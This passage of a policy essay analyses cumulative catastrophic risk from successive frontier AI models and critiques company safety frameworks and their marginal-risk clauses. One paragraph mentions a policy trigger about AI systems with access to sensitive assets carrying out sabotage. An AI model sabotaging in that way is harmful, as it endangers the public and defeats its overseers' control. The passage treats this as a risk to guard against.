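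A limit on the total risk from a series of models avoids the need to foresee later models. The government could cap the total risk from all frontier models at 1% over ten years and subtract each model's risk as it approves them. Five models at 0.2% would use up the total, and the sixth would have to wait. Alternatively, the government could divide the total in advance, as aviation officials did when they split their allowance among a hundred types of failure. With fifty models, each could carry about 0.02%. Either way, a developer who makes its models safer leaves room for more of them, which is a better incentive than a rule that always accepts a risk of 0.2%.

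The 9.5% figure assumes that the models' risks are independent. If all fifty models share one hidden flaw, so that either all of them are dangerous or none is, the total risk is only 0.2%. Without knowing how the risks are related, officials can say only that the total lies between 0.2% and 10%, the sum of the fifty risks. If developers learned enough to make each step a tenth less risky than the one before, the total risk over fifty steps would be about 2%, which is a good argument for tying further scaling to better safeguards.

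### Why the scope stays contested

A limit on a series of five models works only if officials fix the period in advance and do not restart the count. The developer of a sixth model could fairly object that its model is no more dangerous than the first, and that it should not be refused approval because of the first five models' risks, which are in the past. If officials accept this objection and start again from zero, they will approve another five models, then five more, and the limit will have no effect. The same applies to a pause that a legislature keeps renewing.

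Assessing risks together is not always better than assessing them separately, either. An American has very roughly a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a car crash over a lifetime. Anyone who found that unacceptable would have to give up driving, although each trip is very safe and most people think the lifetime risk is worth it. The benefits of fifty AI models add up too, and if both risks and benefits simply add, cost-benefit analysis gives the same verdict whether the models are assessed individually or together. The verdicts can differ under rules with a threshold, which most precautionary principles have.

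Anyone who judges the threat as a series must judge the remedy the same way. Suppose developers have to wait 60 days after each of the fifty steps before starting the next. The waits would add up to 3,000 days, or just over eight years. They would lead to about 164 million deaths, based on the rough estimate used above for a pause of 20 million deaths per year of delay. A single 60-day wait would lead to far fewer deaths than the 100 million in the harm condition, but the series would exceed that number and fail Steel's consistency test. Waits of 30 days would lead to about 82 million deaths and pass.

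Vredenburgh sees no principled way to settle the scope. The narrow and wide scopes recommend different things, so officials cannot look for an option that is right under both, and she expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with the climate. Steel's procedure helps a little because it begins with a safety target, which must specify a period and the developers it covers. A target of "less than 1%" is incomplete until it adds, for example, "over the next ten years, from all developers in the country together", which fixes the scope. People will still disagree about the target, but they will have to do so openly and before they know which company's model comes sixth.

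Some cumulative risks do not come from training models. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes a catastrophe that builds up as many institutions come to depend on AI. She compares this to banks that slowly ran down their cash reserves. Other banks could cover the occasional shortfall, so nothing seemed wrong until the whole system was close to collapse. Regulators would not detect this kind of risk by limiting the size of models. They could instead use stress tests, as central banks now do, to examine what would happen to hospitals, power grids and markets if a widely used model suddenly failed.

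### Rules that companies set for themselves

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), company frameworks tie decisions about development or release to capabilities that the developer has specified in advance. This avoids the problem of compute thresholds becoming outdated, because a model that reaches a specified capability with a tenth of the compute still triggers the rule.

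Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets four such triggers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third is met when AI systems with access to sensitive assets could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth, the automation of research, shows how hard these triggers are to define. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the work. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain. But if human-led progress slowed and AI made up the difference, the overall rate would stay the same and the trigger would not be met. The July version clarifies this point and acknowledges that the trigger has been hard to apply.

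Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge partly because, as one executive put it, unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following those recommendations if others don't.

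It does promise to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match them. In between lies the case where rivals are close behind and their safeguards are weak or unknown. There Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause, but promises none. Since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, this may well be the usual case. (The company can still act voluntarily. Its six-week delay in pretraining followed no incident, according to the passage in StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.)

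The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

### Do such clauses let the threat set the standard?

As with a pause, Steel's consistency test gives the clauses some support only where stopping unilaterally would make a catastrophe more likely. Showing that going ahead adds little to the danger is not enough.

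Anthropic's policy allows an argument of the weaker kind, which it calls marginal risk analysis. The company may justify going ahead partly by the risks that other developers impose anyway. Suppose four companies are building dangerous models, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% if all of them continue, 4.8% if any one stops, and 1% if all of them stop. Each company can truthfully report that it adds only 0.2 percentage points. If each goes ahead on that basis, the public faces a 5% risk that nobody has had to justify. This is the problem of the fifty steps again, with companies in place of models, because the marginal argument uses the narrowest possible scope, assessing each company's contribution separately.

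A single company's narrow scope is understandable because the company controls only its own models. A government doesn't have that excuse, because it can bind all four companies. If it accepted marginal arguments from each of them, it would let the level of protection depend on the threat.

The clauses also treat uncertainty unevenly. Anthropic is bound to wait only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, but it can stop waiting once it "no longer believe[s]" that it has a significant lead. According to the policy, the company will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and neither promise to delay then applies. Doubt about rivals thus becomes a reason not to take a precaution, which goes against the meta-rule. The opposite default, waiting until there is clear evidence of a careless rival, would be just as uneven, since the rival may also be a serious threat.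 A consistent policy would require the same quality of evidence to start a delay as to end one.

Anthropic does limit how far its standards can fall. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a marginal argument, the company must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, and get approval from its board and from a separate trust. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about these constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

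That worry is reasonable even if every company is sincere. Suppose two companies have the same clause and each hears a rumour that the other has dropped a safeguard. If both respond by dropping their own, each can then cite the other's decision as proof that it was right.
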